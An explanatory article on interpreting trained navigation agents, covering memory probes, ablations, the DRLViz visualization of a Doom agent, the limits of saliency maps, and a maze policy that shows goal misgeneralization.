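# Explaining Trained Navigation Agents: Tools for Reading Their Memory and Decisions

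## What a navigation agent remembers and what an explanation must show

A navigation agent is a program that moves a real or simulated body through a space towards a goal. Older robots built a map and ran a route-finding algorithm over it, and an engineer could inspect that map. Since the second half of the 2010s, many researchers have instead trained neural networks to handle the whole task. The network takes in camera images or other sensor readings and outputs movements, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the movements earn a high reward.

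Most of these networks carry a memory from one step to the next, stored as hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers whose contents nobody designed. Explaining a trained agent largely means finding out what those numbers represent and how they affect where the agent goes. This helps people repair the agent when it fails. An agent that takes the wrong turn at a junction may have missed a landmark, detected it but not kept it in memory, or kept it in memory without it affecting the turn. These failures look the same from outside but need different repairs.

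### The navigation task

An episode starts when the experimenters place the agent in an environment, and ends when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of time. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks one action from a short list. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) had four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, and stop.

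*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), written by a working group on evaluation, distinguishes goals given as a point (coordinates relative to the start), an object ("refrigerator") or an area ("kitchen"). Coordinates don't describe what the destination looks like, whereas an agent sent to find a refrigerator needs prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them. In other tasks, the agent isn't told the goal and has to discover it from reward. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studied such an agent in a simulator that runs on the video game Doom. The agent had to collect four items in a fixed order, which it could learn only from the rewards.

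### Why a partial view requires memory

Unlike a chess program, which sees the whole board, the Doom agent sees only a 90-degree wedge in front of it. In ForageWorld, a simulated foraging task from *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees a window of 9 by 11 cells in a world of 96 by 96, about one per cent of the total.

Suppose an agent has passed a key in a side room and now stands in a corridor where the key is out of sight. The image in front of it is the same whether the key lies behind it to the left or to the right, but the best action differs. An agent without memory is a fixed rule from image to action, so it must behave identically in both situations and will be wrong in one of them. A recurrent network gets round this by keeping a vector of numbers and updating it at every step:

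h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(h_t)

Here o_t is the observation at step t and h_t is the memory state, also called the hidden state, which is the vector the agent carries forward. The function f combines the previous memory state with the new observation, and the policy π turns the result into an action a_t. Training sets the numbers inside both functions. In the agent of Jaunet and colleagues, for example, a stack of image-processing layers first condenses each picture, f is a gated recurrent unit (a common type of recurrent layer), and h_t has 128 entries between −1 and 1. The policy gives each action a probability, and the trained agent takes the most probable one. A unit is a single entry of the memory state, followed over time.

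In these equations, the past can affect the current decision only through h_{t−1}, apart from traces in the world itself, such as the agent's position after its earlier moves. The memory state is therefore the right place to look for what the agent remembers. But the current observation also feeds into h_t, so finding a fact there while the agent can see the evidence for it does little to show that the agent remembers it. Facts that have gone out of view are a better test of memory.

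Experiments confirm that navigation agents need memory. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the recurrent part of their agent with a network that keeps no information between steps, performance fell markedly. Wijmans and colleagues found that agents without vision reached their goal in about 95% of episodes with memory, but almost never without it.

### Success rate and SPL

Researchers mostly report two scores. The first, the success rate, is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommended counting an episode as a success only if the agent itself signals that it has finished and is then within a set distance of the goal, so that an agent gets no credit for passing the goal by chance. They measured that distance along the shortest walkable path, because a goal on the other side of a wall can be a long walk away.

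SPL, short for success weighted by path length, adds efficiency:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and p_i is the length of the path that the agent took. The maximum in the denominator stops an episode from scoring above 1 when the agent halts slightly short of the goal. Four invented episodes show the arithmetic:

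| Episode | Shortest path | Path taken | Success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m | yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 m | 20 m | yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 m | 8 m | yes | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 m | 15 m | no | 0 |

The success rate is 3/4, or 75%. SPL is 2.25/4, or about 0.56.

Both scores remain in standard use, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still defines them this way for object goals. They are hard to compare across benchmarks, partly because the success distance varies. It was 0.2 metres in the blind-agent experiments, while *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as typical for agents that follow spoken or written directions. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) listed further weaknesses of SPL. It does not penalize turning on the spot, and long routes leave more room for inefficient movement than short ones,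 so SPL cannot be used to compare datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length.

The scores have a more basic limit for explaining an agent. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that an agent that takes a perfect route half the time and fails otherwise has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. The score doesn't distinguish between these very different navigators or show what either of them stored on the way.

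### Four questions for an explanation

Over seven months Jaunet and colleagues held twelve meetings with three specialists in deep learning and noted how such people examine a trained agent. They replayed videos of episodes, printed out the network's internal values and scanned the printout by eye for anything odd. From this the group drew four design goals for DRLViz, an interactive display of an agent's memory. Recast as questions, the goals suit any method of explaining a navigation agent:

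1. Where and when did the agent decide?
2. What does its memory contain?
3. Which contents go with which places and times?
4. Which part of the memory carries a given strategy?

The first is less obvious than it looks, because a turn may have been determined twenty steps before the agent makes it, when a landmark came into view. The second goes somewhat beyond the original goal of displaying the memory's structure, since a viewer looking at 128 coloured rows must still work out what they represent. The third links what the memory holds to the agent's trajectory. For instance, a unit may change value whenever the agent enters a particular room. In the fourth, a strategy is a pattern of behaviour that lasts many steps, such as following a wall or collecting items in order. The part that carries it is a memory subspace, which is a subset of the units, or of directions in the memory state, studied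 apart from the rest.

### Four grades of evidence

We can sort the evidence for answers to these questions into four grades, from weakest to strongest: a visible pattern, a successful decoder, a change in behaviour after an intervention, and an account of the mechanism.

The grading follows a distinction from the study of causation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about the insides of language models into three levels: what occurs together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Patterns and decoders both provide evidence only at the first level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the group judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence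 allowed. They called these potential gaps because readers interpret verbs like "encodes" differently.

A visible pattern is something a person notices in a plot, such as a unit that flips from negative to positive just as the agent picks up an item. Such patterns are easy to find and a good source of ideas, but with a hundred units and several hundred steps, some unit will match almost any event by accident. Jaunet and colleagues therefore treated what experts spotted in their display as hypotheses to test elsewhere.

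Saliency maps belong in this grade too. A saliency map shows which parts of the input image most affect the agent's output. One common way to compute it is to estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that these maps can highlight features to which a network is insensitive, and that different methods can disagree substantially on the same input. If the agent has memory, a map of the current image also leaves out whatever the agent saw earlier.

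A decoder is a small model trained to read a fact from the memory state without changing the agent; many papers call it a probe. Researchers run the trained agent, record its memory state and the true value of the fact at each step, fit the decoder on part of the recordings and test it on the rest. They usually choose a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the units. Barez and colleagues advise keeping decoders simple, because a complex one may compute the fact from information that only correlates with it.

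A decoder's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is to train the same decoder on random labels, which shows how much it can achieve through flexibility alone. Another is the untrained control, which runs the same analysis on a network with random weights. A random recurrent network still mixes past inputs into its state, so a decoder can often recover something from it, and only the trained agent's accuracy above that level reflects what training added. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the fact may be missing or may be present in a form that this decoder cannot read.

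### Present is not the same as used

Even with every baseline in place, a perfect decoder shows only that the information is present in memory, not that the policy uses it. For example, a toy agent might have a memory state with two units, h₁ and h₂. Early in each episode, it passes a door that is randomly open or shut and a key that is randomly red or blue. h₁ becomes +1 if the door is open and −1 if it is shut, while h₂ becomes +1 if the key is red and −1 if it is blue. Each unit then holds its value without affecting the other. At a fork some steps later, the policy computes 1·h₁ + 0·h₂ and turns left if the result is positive, otherwise right.

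| Door | Key | Memory state | Decoded colour | Turn | Turn with unit 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | red | (+1, +1) | red | left | left |
| open | blue | (+1, −1) | blue | left | left |
| shut | red | (−1, +1) | red | right | right |
| shut | blue | (−1, −1) | blue | right | right |

A decoder that uses the sign of unit 2 correctly identifies the key's colour every time, but the last column shows that the colour does not affect the turn. Setting unit 1 to zero, by contrast, makes the agent turn right in all four cases.

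The operation in the last column is an ablation, which means removing a unit's information by setting the unit to zero or to its average, then measuring the change in behaviour. The average is often safer because the unit may never be zero in normal running, so setting it to zero may make the agent fail merely because its memory state is abnormal. In a real recurrent network, the test must also run for many steps, because a unit that doesn't affect the current action can still affect a later one by feeding into other units through f.

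When the decoder spreads its weights over many units, there is no single unit to remove. Researchers can then subtract the part of the memory state that lies along the decoder's weight vector w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For the toy agent w is (0, 1), and the formula returns (h₁, 0), the same ablation as before.

An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged does not show whether the agent uses the information either. If both units of the toy agent hold the key's colour and the policy follows the sign of h₁ + h₂, removing one unit shrinks the sum from 2 to 1, or from −2 to −1, and the turn stays the same. The agent relies completely on the colour, but either unit alone is enough to supply it. Barez and colleagues cite this kind of redundancy as a reason not to infer from unchanged performance that a network does not use the information.

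The gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses first drew attention in research on language. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined whether networks that process text rely on the information that decoders find in them, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted that some researchers had taken a decoder's success as showing how a network performs its task. The same problem appears in newer systems. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small recurrent network that solves Sudokus, mazes and other grid puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. Decoders recovered facts about the emerging solution, such as whether a proposed path joined start and goal, with about 90% accuracy, but removing the decoders' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. The network did rely on its internal state as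 a whole, since ablating one of the two states at every step cut the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 percentage points. This network sees the entire maze at once and doesn't move through it, so the result does not carry over directly to navigation agents. It does show that the gap can occur outside the toy case, and that ablations need a random control as much as decoders do.

### From intervention to mechanism

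Experimenters can intervene on an agent in several ways. Ablation removes information to test whether the agent's behaviour gets worse without it. A memory transplant starts one agent with the memory state that another agent built, to test whether it behaves as if it had made the other's journey. Steering adds to or overwrites internal activity to change what the agent does. Transplants and steering both test whether supplying information is enough to produce a behaviour, and a part of memory can pass this test but fail the ablation test, or the reverse.

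A successful intervention of either kind shows that a part influences the behaviour under the conditions tested, but that part may not be the only one that can produce it. Joshi and colleagues stress that several components may each be sufficient, and Barez and colleagues add that steering can work through pathways the network does not normally use for that purpose.

An account of the mechanism must show how a fact enters the memory state, what keeps it there and how it changes the action. It should also predict the results of untried interventions. For the toy agent in the table, seeing the door sets unit 1, the update function copies that value forward at each step, and the policy turns left if the value is positive. This account predicts that flipping unit 1 at any point between the door and the fork will reverse the turn, whatever the colour of the key.

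## Viewing memory over an episode: the DRLViz tool and a Doom agent

DRLViz, a browser tool that Jaunet and colleagues published in *Computer Graphics Forum* in 2020, helps researchers choose which of an agent's hundred or more units to ablate. It uses a recording of an episode to show what the trained agent saw, did and stored, all on one screen with a shared timeline. It mostly yields visible patterns, the weakest grade of evidence. The tool and the tests around it give a good idea of how far researchers can trust such patterns.

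### The agent and its task

At the start of each episode, the Doom simulator, ViZDoom, places the agent, the walls and four items at random. The agent must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere (a blue globe), in that order. Taking an item out of order kills the agent, and an episode lasts at most 525 steps. Each correct item adds 0.5 points, a failure subtracts 0.25 and every step subtracts 0.0001. The step penalties total only about 0.05 over a full episode, but training also discounts later rewards by one per cent per step, which favours short routes.

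Because the order is fixed, an agent that finds the soul-sphere early cannot take it and has to return later, so remembering its position would save a search. Jaunet (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, that the design was meant to push the agent towards learning where things are. Simpler tasks, in which the agent can take an object as soon as it finds it, don't create that pressure.

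At each step the network receives a 112 by 64 pixel colour image. Three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, reduce it to 32 grids of 10 by 4 numbers, and another layer condenses these into a list of features. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) then uses the features to update its 128-unit memory state. The last layer uses this state to compute probabilities for five actions: forward, left, right, forward-left and forward-right. The agent cannot step backwards, so it has to turn round to leave a dead end.

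A GRU updates each unit i by blending its old value with a newly computed candidate c:

h_{t,i} = (1 − z_{t,i}) · h_{t−1,i} + z_{t,i} · c_{t,i}

The network computes the gate z, a number between 0 and 1, from the current features and the previous memory state. While z stays near 0, the unit keeps its value, so a single unit can store a fact for hundreds of steps.

Jaunet and colleagues trained the agent on 5 million frames with advantage actor-critic, a standard method that learns a policy and an estimate of future reward. They then recorded 20 episodes with different layouts. Recording does not change the agent, so DRLViz shows the agent as it normally runs.

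### What the screen shows

The largest panel is a heat map of the memory, with one row for each of the 128 units and one column for each step. Blue cells show negative values, orange cells show positive values, and greyish cells show values close to zero. A unit that keeps one value for a long time appears as a horizontal stripe. An event that changes many units at once appears as a vertical edge.

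DRLViz plots derived metrics below the heat map on the same time axis, calculating them from the simulator's records and the agent's outputs. They cover the agent's health, when it collects an item, whether an item is in view and at what angle, how much the agent's heading varies over three consecutive steps, and how ambiguous its choice of action is. A stacked area chart shows the five action probabilities. The user can drag a metric onto the heat map to look for rows that change with it.

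Other panels show the camera image, with an optional saliency overlay, and a top-down map of the agent's trajectory. One slider moves every panel to the same step.

To see what the memory holds when the agent stands in front of a health pack, a user drags a selection over that place on the trajectory map, and the heat map keeps only the steps the agent spent there. The user then re-orders the rows by one of four criteria, which brings the highest-scoring units together, and drags vertically to select the first few. These units form a small memory subspace that may be related to health packs. Because the tool preserves the ordering, the user can follow them through the rest of the episode and through other episodes.

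In one such comparison, Jaunet and colleagues found that more units were active when the agent faced health packs than when it faced dead ends, and suggested that the extra units might encode information about the packs. The two sets of images also differ in other ways, so the extra activity could have another cause. The researchers interpreted the high variation in heading and high decision ambiguity at dead ends as hesitation.

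### The t-SNE view

Another panel draws each step of the episode as a dot, using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method for showing high-dimensional data on a plane. A memory state of 128 numbers is a point in a 128-dimensional space. For each pair of points i and j, t-SNE computes a similarity p_ij, which is high for close neighbours and falls quickly with distance. It then places the same points on a plane, computes similarities q_ij between them there, and moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch:

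C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair with a high p_ij and a low q_ij adds a lot to this sum, so neighbours in memory usually end up as neighbours in the picture. Pairs that are far apart in memory have a p_ij near zero and add almost nothing directly, wherever they are placed in the picture. The distance between clusters and the size of a cluster therefore mean little.

Researchers had already drawn a navigation agent's memory this way. Jaunet and colleagues thought people could learn little about what the memory does from the picture alone, so they linked it to the other panels. A user can circle a cluster of dots and see the matching steps in the heat map. All three experts who later tried the tool rated this view the most useful.

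It is easy to read too much into these clusters. A GRU blends each new memory state with the last one, so consecutive steps tend to lie close together. t-SNE may group them even if the agent behaves no differently during those steps than at other times.

### Four ways to order the units

The rows of the heat map start in an arbitrary order. DRLViz offers four scores for sorting them, where h_{t,i} is the value of unit i at step t:

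activation(i) = Σ_t |h_{t,i}|

change(i) = Σ_t |h_{t,i} − h_{t+1,i}|

stable(i) = 1 / change(i)

similar(i) = | average of h_i over the episode − average of h_i over a selected interval |

Despite its name, the last score is high for units that behave differently during the interval. Jaunet and colleagues describe it as comparing the interval with the time outside it, but their formula uses the average over the whole episode. Both versions rank the units in the same order because they differ only by a factor that is the same for every unit.

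An invented example, with a memory of three units over four steps, shows how the scores differ. The agent collects an item between steps 2 and 3, and the selected interval for the last score is steps 3 and 4.

| Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Activation | Change | Stable | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0 |
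| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.025 |

Unit A is the one worth finding, because its value flips when the agent collects the item and then holds. The "activation" and "stable" criteria both rank unit C first, although its value barely changes. The "change" criterion ranks the flickering unit B first. The "similar" criterion picks out unit A, but only because the user already knew which interval to select.

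Selecting an interval also helps with the other scores. Within steps 3 and 4, unit A is constant and the other two units change, so unit A now ranks first on the stable score. (The formula divides by zero for a constant unit, but this would be rare in a real memory.) Two of the three experts preferred the stable score for this kind of search, and the third preferred the change score.

Jaunet and colleagues assume that the units with high activation scores are the ones most involved in decisions. They argue that modern training methods make a large value in an unused unit highly improbable. But a unit's effect on the action also depends on the weights applied to it. The toy agent in the previous section, for example, held the key's colour at full strength in a unit whose weight in the policy was zero. Jaunet and colleagues considered using gradients, which estimate how much the action probabilities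 would shift if each unit changed slightly. They decided against it because they wanted to study actions over a whole episode, and because showing both activations and gradients would have made the tool harder to use.

### Measuring ambiguity

The ambiguity metric is meant to show when the agent is unsure. It is 1 minus the variance V of the action probabilities p_a, which for five actions is

V = (1/5) Σ (p_a − 1/5)² = (1/5) Σ p_a² − 1/25

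Jaunet and colleagues give the metric a range from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure) because the variance lies between 0 and 1. But the five probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most 1 and the variance V is at most 1/5 − 1/25 = 0.16. The unscaled score therefore ranges only from 0.84 to 1. Dividing the variance by its maximum gives the score the full range from 0 to 1.

| Action probabilities | V | 1 − V | 1 − V/0.16 |
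|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.9, then 0.025 four times | 0.1225 | 0.8775 | 0.23 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 five times | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the unscaled version, a completely certain agent still scores 0.84, which looks like strong doubt to anyone who expects a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum variance, and therefore the lowest possible score, also depends on the number of actions. For the eight-action agent in *RLMViz*, an earlier prototype (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), the lowest possible score would be about 0.89. Unscaled scores are therefore not comparable between agents with different numbers of actions.

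Even after rescaling, an even split between forward and forward-left gets the same score as an even split between left and right, although the first choice hardly affects the route and the second sends the agent in one of two opposite directions.

### What three experts found

Jaunet and colleagues tested DRLViz with three researchers who build such agents. Each watched a ten-minute demonstration, explored the recordings while thinking aloud, filled in a questionnaire and discussed the tool. Sessions averaged about an hour, including 35 minutes with the tool.

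The first expert selected the interval between collecting the health pack and collecting the soul-sphere, then sorted the units by change. Two units were blue throughout the interval and grey for the rest of the episode. He called them flags, meaning units that hold a yes-or-no fact, and thought they recorded that the agent had collected the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere. But both units became active four steps before the agent reached the pack, which fits "the pack is close" or "about to collect it" at least as well. Distinguishing these interpretations would require episodes in which the agent approaches a health pack without taking it.

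He also noticed in the chart of action probabilities that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed it in a dead end, turning by up to 180 degrees to get out. Later in the episode it returned to the same dead end, and he concluded that the memory did not encode the dead end. This is plausible, but the agent could also have returned if its memory did encode the dead end and its policy did not use that information.

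The second expert sorted the memory units by the "stable" criterion and found one that became active when the health pack first came into view and stayed active until the agent had collected both the red armour and the pack. He thought the unit indicated that the agent had seen the health pack. Since the unit switched off at collection, the pattern better fits a unit indicating that the agent had seen the pack but not yet collected it.

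His other observation came from the saliency overlay. In one episode, the overlay did not highlight the soul-sphere when it came into view before the agent had collected the red armour, and the heat map showed no visible change. When the agent met the soul-sphere again with the first three items collected, the overlay highlighted it, and both the memory and the agent's behaviour changed. He first thought the agent had not perceived the item, then concluded that it had ignored it on purpose. The network's structure gives some support to the idea that memory played a role. The convolutional layers receive only the current image, so two identical views produce identical features whatever the agent has collected, and any difference in response would have to arise in the GRU. But the two views in the episode may have differed in distance or angle, and nobody reported checking this.

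The third expert's method was the most instructive. He circled a cluster in the t-SNE view that corresponded to the period from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view, then sorted the units by the "stable" criterion. One unit was blue until the green armour appeared and orange from then on, so he first thought it indicated that the agent had seen the green armour. He then checked other episodes. In one, the unit was grey at the start, where he would have expected blue because the agent had not yet seen the green armour. The replay showed no armour in view at that point, whereas the first episode had begun with the red armour in view. In another episode, the green armour was visible from the start and the unit was orange throughout. He then concluded that the unit responds to armour in general. When it stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, even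 with the red armour in view, he added that it also encodes the collection of the green armour.

The description of this unit based on a single episode was wrong, and two more episodes were enough to show this. The case also justifies keeping the sign in the colour scale, because blue and orange seem to have meant different things, and a heat map of absolute values would have hidden the switch between them.

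Together, the experts concluded that the agent works on one item at a time and stores which items it has collected, not the positions of all the items it has seen. If so, the task did not produce the map-like memory it was designed to encourage. But the evidence that the agent does not store these positions is weak. The heat map shows no stripe for them, but a position spread over forty units would not produce a stripe in any single row. Testing whether the memory contains positions would require a decoder.

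The study is also limited as a test of the tool. According to the published paper, the three experts came from two laboratories, and the first had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator in designing DRLViz. Jaunet's summary of his doctoral project, *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead says that all three were from his own laboratory and took no part in the design. He adds that early reviewers considered the evaluation a weak point, and that experts on such specific agents are scarce.

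All three experts found it unintuitive to narrow the memory down to a few units, and hard to do so without losing sight of the rows they cared about. Jaunet and colleagues accepted that this interaction only partly met their goal of isolating the part of memory tied to a behaviour. The third expert suggested sorting the rows by a derived metric, so that units that respond when an item comes into view would appear at the top.

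### Removing half of the memory

The experts had noticed that some units stayed nearly inactive and that others duplicated each other. Jaunet and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent could do without half of its memory. They used a different agent, with 512 units, and an easier scenario in which the agent loses health over time and must collect health packs and avoid poison. They ranked the units by activation, kept the top 256 and multiplied the rest by zero. They averaged each result over 100 episodes.

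| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 units | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Top 256 units | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

The reduced agent survived for about 2% fewer steps and took about 9% more poison. Its movements looked slightly more erratic in replays. The researchers hypothesized that at least 256 of the units are not essential.

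The result is hard to interpret because neither the paper nor Jaunet's thesis reports the same test with a random half of the units. If any 256 units would work equally well, the test shows that the memory is larger than this task needs and does not support the activation ranking. Removing the top half instead would also have been informative.

Removing the units with the lowest activation is also a mild test, because their values are already near zero and setting them to zero changes the memory state less than removing any other half would. The averages come without a measure of spread, so it's unclear whether the 10-step difference is more than chance variation. Episodes also end at 525 steps, so two agents that both survive almost to the end can't differ by much.

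*What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), a companion web page, lets visitors remove units from a small agent that has 32 memory units and watch its route on the four-item task. Some random reductions made the agent turn away from an item, circle on the spot or skip items, while after others it could still finish. How badly it failed depended more on which units were missing than on how many. With only the eight units that changed most, the agent almost reached the last item before time ran out. The authors then hand-picked five more units that had been active near the end of the full-memory run, and with these 13 units the agent completed the task.

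These results all come from a single episode. The five extra units were chosen by examining that same episode, so completing that episode with them does not independently test the selection. Jaunet says the result needs checking over many episodes. Jaunet and colleagues also released a script that takes an ordering of the units and the number to keep, and produces a reduced run for display in DRLViz.

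### Can saliency maps explain an agent?

The interpretation of the ignored soul-sphere relied on a saliency map. At about the time DRLViz came out, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) systematically critiqued this kind of inference in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

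Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on agents that play Atari games. Ordinary saliency methods alter pixels, for example by blurring a patch, which produces images the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used a re-implementation of the games that let them change the game's state, so every test image was one the game could show. They reasoned that if a saliency map reveals a concept the agent has learned, the highlighting should follow that concept when it moves.

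In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when the experimenters moved the wall sideways or mirrored the scene, it did not reliably highlight the tunnel in its new position.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display. The experimenters reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent's behaviour did depend on the score, but the map was of little use for predicting when altering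 the score would reduce the reward.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they come closer, an impression the experimenters themselves had formed from watching the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploration but should not serve as explanations on their own. They tested only agents without recurrent memory. They warned that repeated interventions would work poorly on recurrent agents, because each change would leave traces in memory.

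One intervention would still help test whether memory affects how the Doom agent responds to the soul-sphere. An experimenter could present the same image of the soul-sphere twice, first with a memory state recorded before the agent collected the red armour and then with one recorded after it collected the health pack. If the action probabilities favoured moving towards the soul-sphere only in the second case, the memory state would have to be the cause, since the image was the same.

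### Later tools for viewing memory

There are still few tools of this kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five visual toolkits, including DRLViz, and three works that map the internal representations of Atari-playing networks. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names only DRLViz and DRLIVE (2021) as tools that display the memory of recurrent agents.

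DRLViz's derived metrics need a simulator that provides the position of everything, and beyond roughly 1,200 steps or 1,000 units each cell of the heat map becomes smaller than a pixel. Its saliency overlay covers only the current image. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) uses pictures to show which past pixels persist in memory, measured by their effect on the policy. It also separates two effects that an ordinary score combines. The observability gap is the performance an agent loses because it has to infer the state of the game from partial views. The memory bias is the difference in performance between an agent with memory and one without it on a task where everything is visible and memory should not be needed.

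Heat maps of memory over time have also been used on much larger networks. *μVLA* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. The memory consists of 64 tokens, each of which is a vector, whereas each unit in the Doom agent's memory is a single number. For each of five tasks, a card combines a strip of camera frames, a plot of each token's length, a plot of how far each token has turned since the previous step, and a heat map of the lengths. In a task where the robot must remember a colour, a band of tokens grows longer during steps 5 to 9, when the cue is visible. The lengths show that something changed but do not identify the colour. Each card also shows one successful episode, so failed attempts might look the same.

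*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) goes further by pairing the pictures with decoders. Its agents carry a summary vector from one segment of a task to the next. For a maze that the agent attempts repeatedly over 4,000 steps, a grid shows how similar each summary is to every other. In other plots, each dot is the summary from one task, coloured by a fact the agent has to remember. The dots in DRLViz's t-SNE view aren't coloured this way, so the user has to replay the steps to guess what a cluster stands for.

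Linear decoders then quantify what the coloured plots suggest. The experimenters fitted them on 64 tasks and tested them on 256 others. In a task that hides a key and a door, the decoders recovered the key's row and column well in every training run, but the door's position less well. In a counting task, they recovered all four running counts almost perfectly. Testing on held-out tasks guards against the mistake that the third DRLViz expert caught by opening more episodes, but a decoder's success doesn't show whether the policy uses the decoded information.

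## Explaining choices at forks: a maze-solving network without memory

To find out whether a policy uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the agent's internal activity and see where the agent goes. This is easiest in an agent without memory. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied why one such agent, a simulated mouse looking for cheese, sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to a corner where there is none.

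### The network and its training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network on mazes from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but they kept it in the top-right corner during training, so going to the cheese and going to that corner earned the same reward. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralization because the agent still navigates well but pursues the wrong goal.

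Mini and colleagues trained 15 networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese somewhere in the top-right n by n squares. They mostly studied the network with n = 5, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

At each step, the network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture of the whole maze. Fifteen convolutional layers process the picture, and the network outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, right, down, left and stay. The researchers' forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), confirms that the network has no recurrent state. The agent therefore chooses each action by applying a fixed rule to the current picture, a_t = π(o_t). It can navigate without memory because every picture shows the whole maze.

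Every decision therefore depends only on the current picture. The route the mouse took to a square makes no difference, so researchers can place the mouse on each free square, run the network once and draw an arrow for the direction it favours. The arrows show the whole policy for that maze, and a second set drawn after an edit shows everything the edit changed. An edit to one step also does not carry over to the next, which avoids the problem that Atrey and colleagues foresaw with recurrent agents. Edits to recurrent memory can persist and interact with later observations.

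### Predicting the choice at a fork

These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner start out the same and may then divide. Mini and colleagues called the square where they divide the decision square. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is also the accuracy of a rule that always predicts "cheese".

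To improve on this rule, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Of the 11 measurements they tried, six beat the rule on their own. Several of the six measure nearly the same thing, which can make the weights unstable or even reverse their signs. The researchers therefore refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three distances whose weights never changed sign:

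P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = 1.355 − 1.405 d₁ − 0.577 d₂ − 0.516 d₃

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| d₁: cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| d₂: decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| d₃: decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three distances, the accuracy was 82.4%. The distances must be standardized, because raw distances of ten or twenty squares would make P nearly zero in most mazes. All the weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to go for cheese that is farther away. The distance from the cheese to the corner affects the prediction most.

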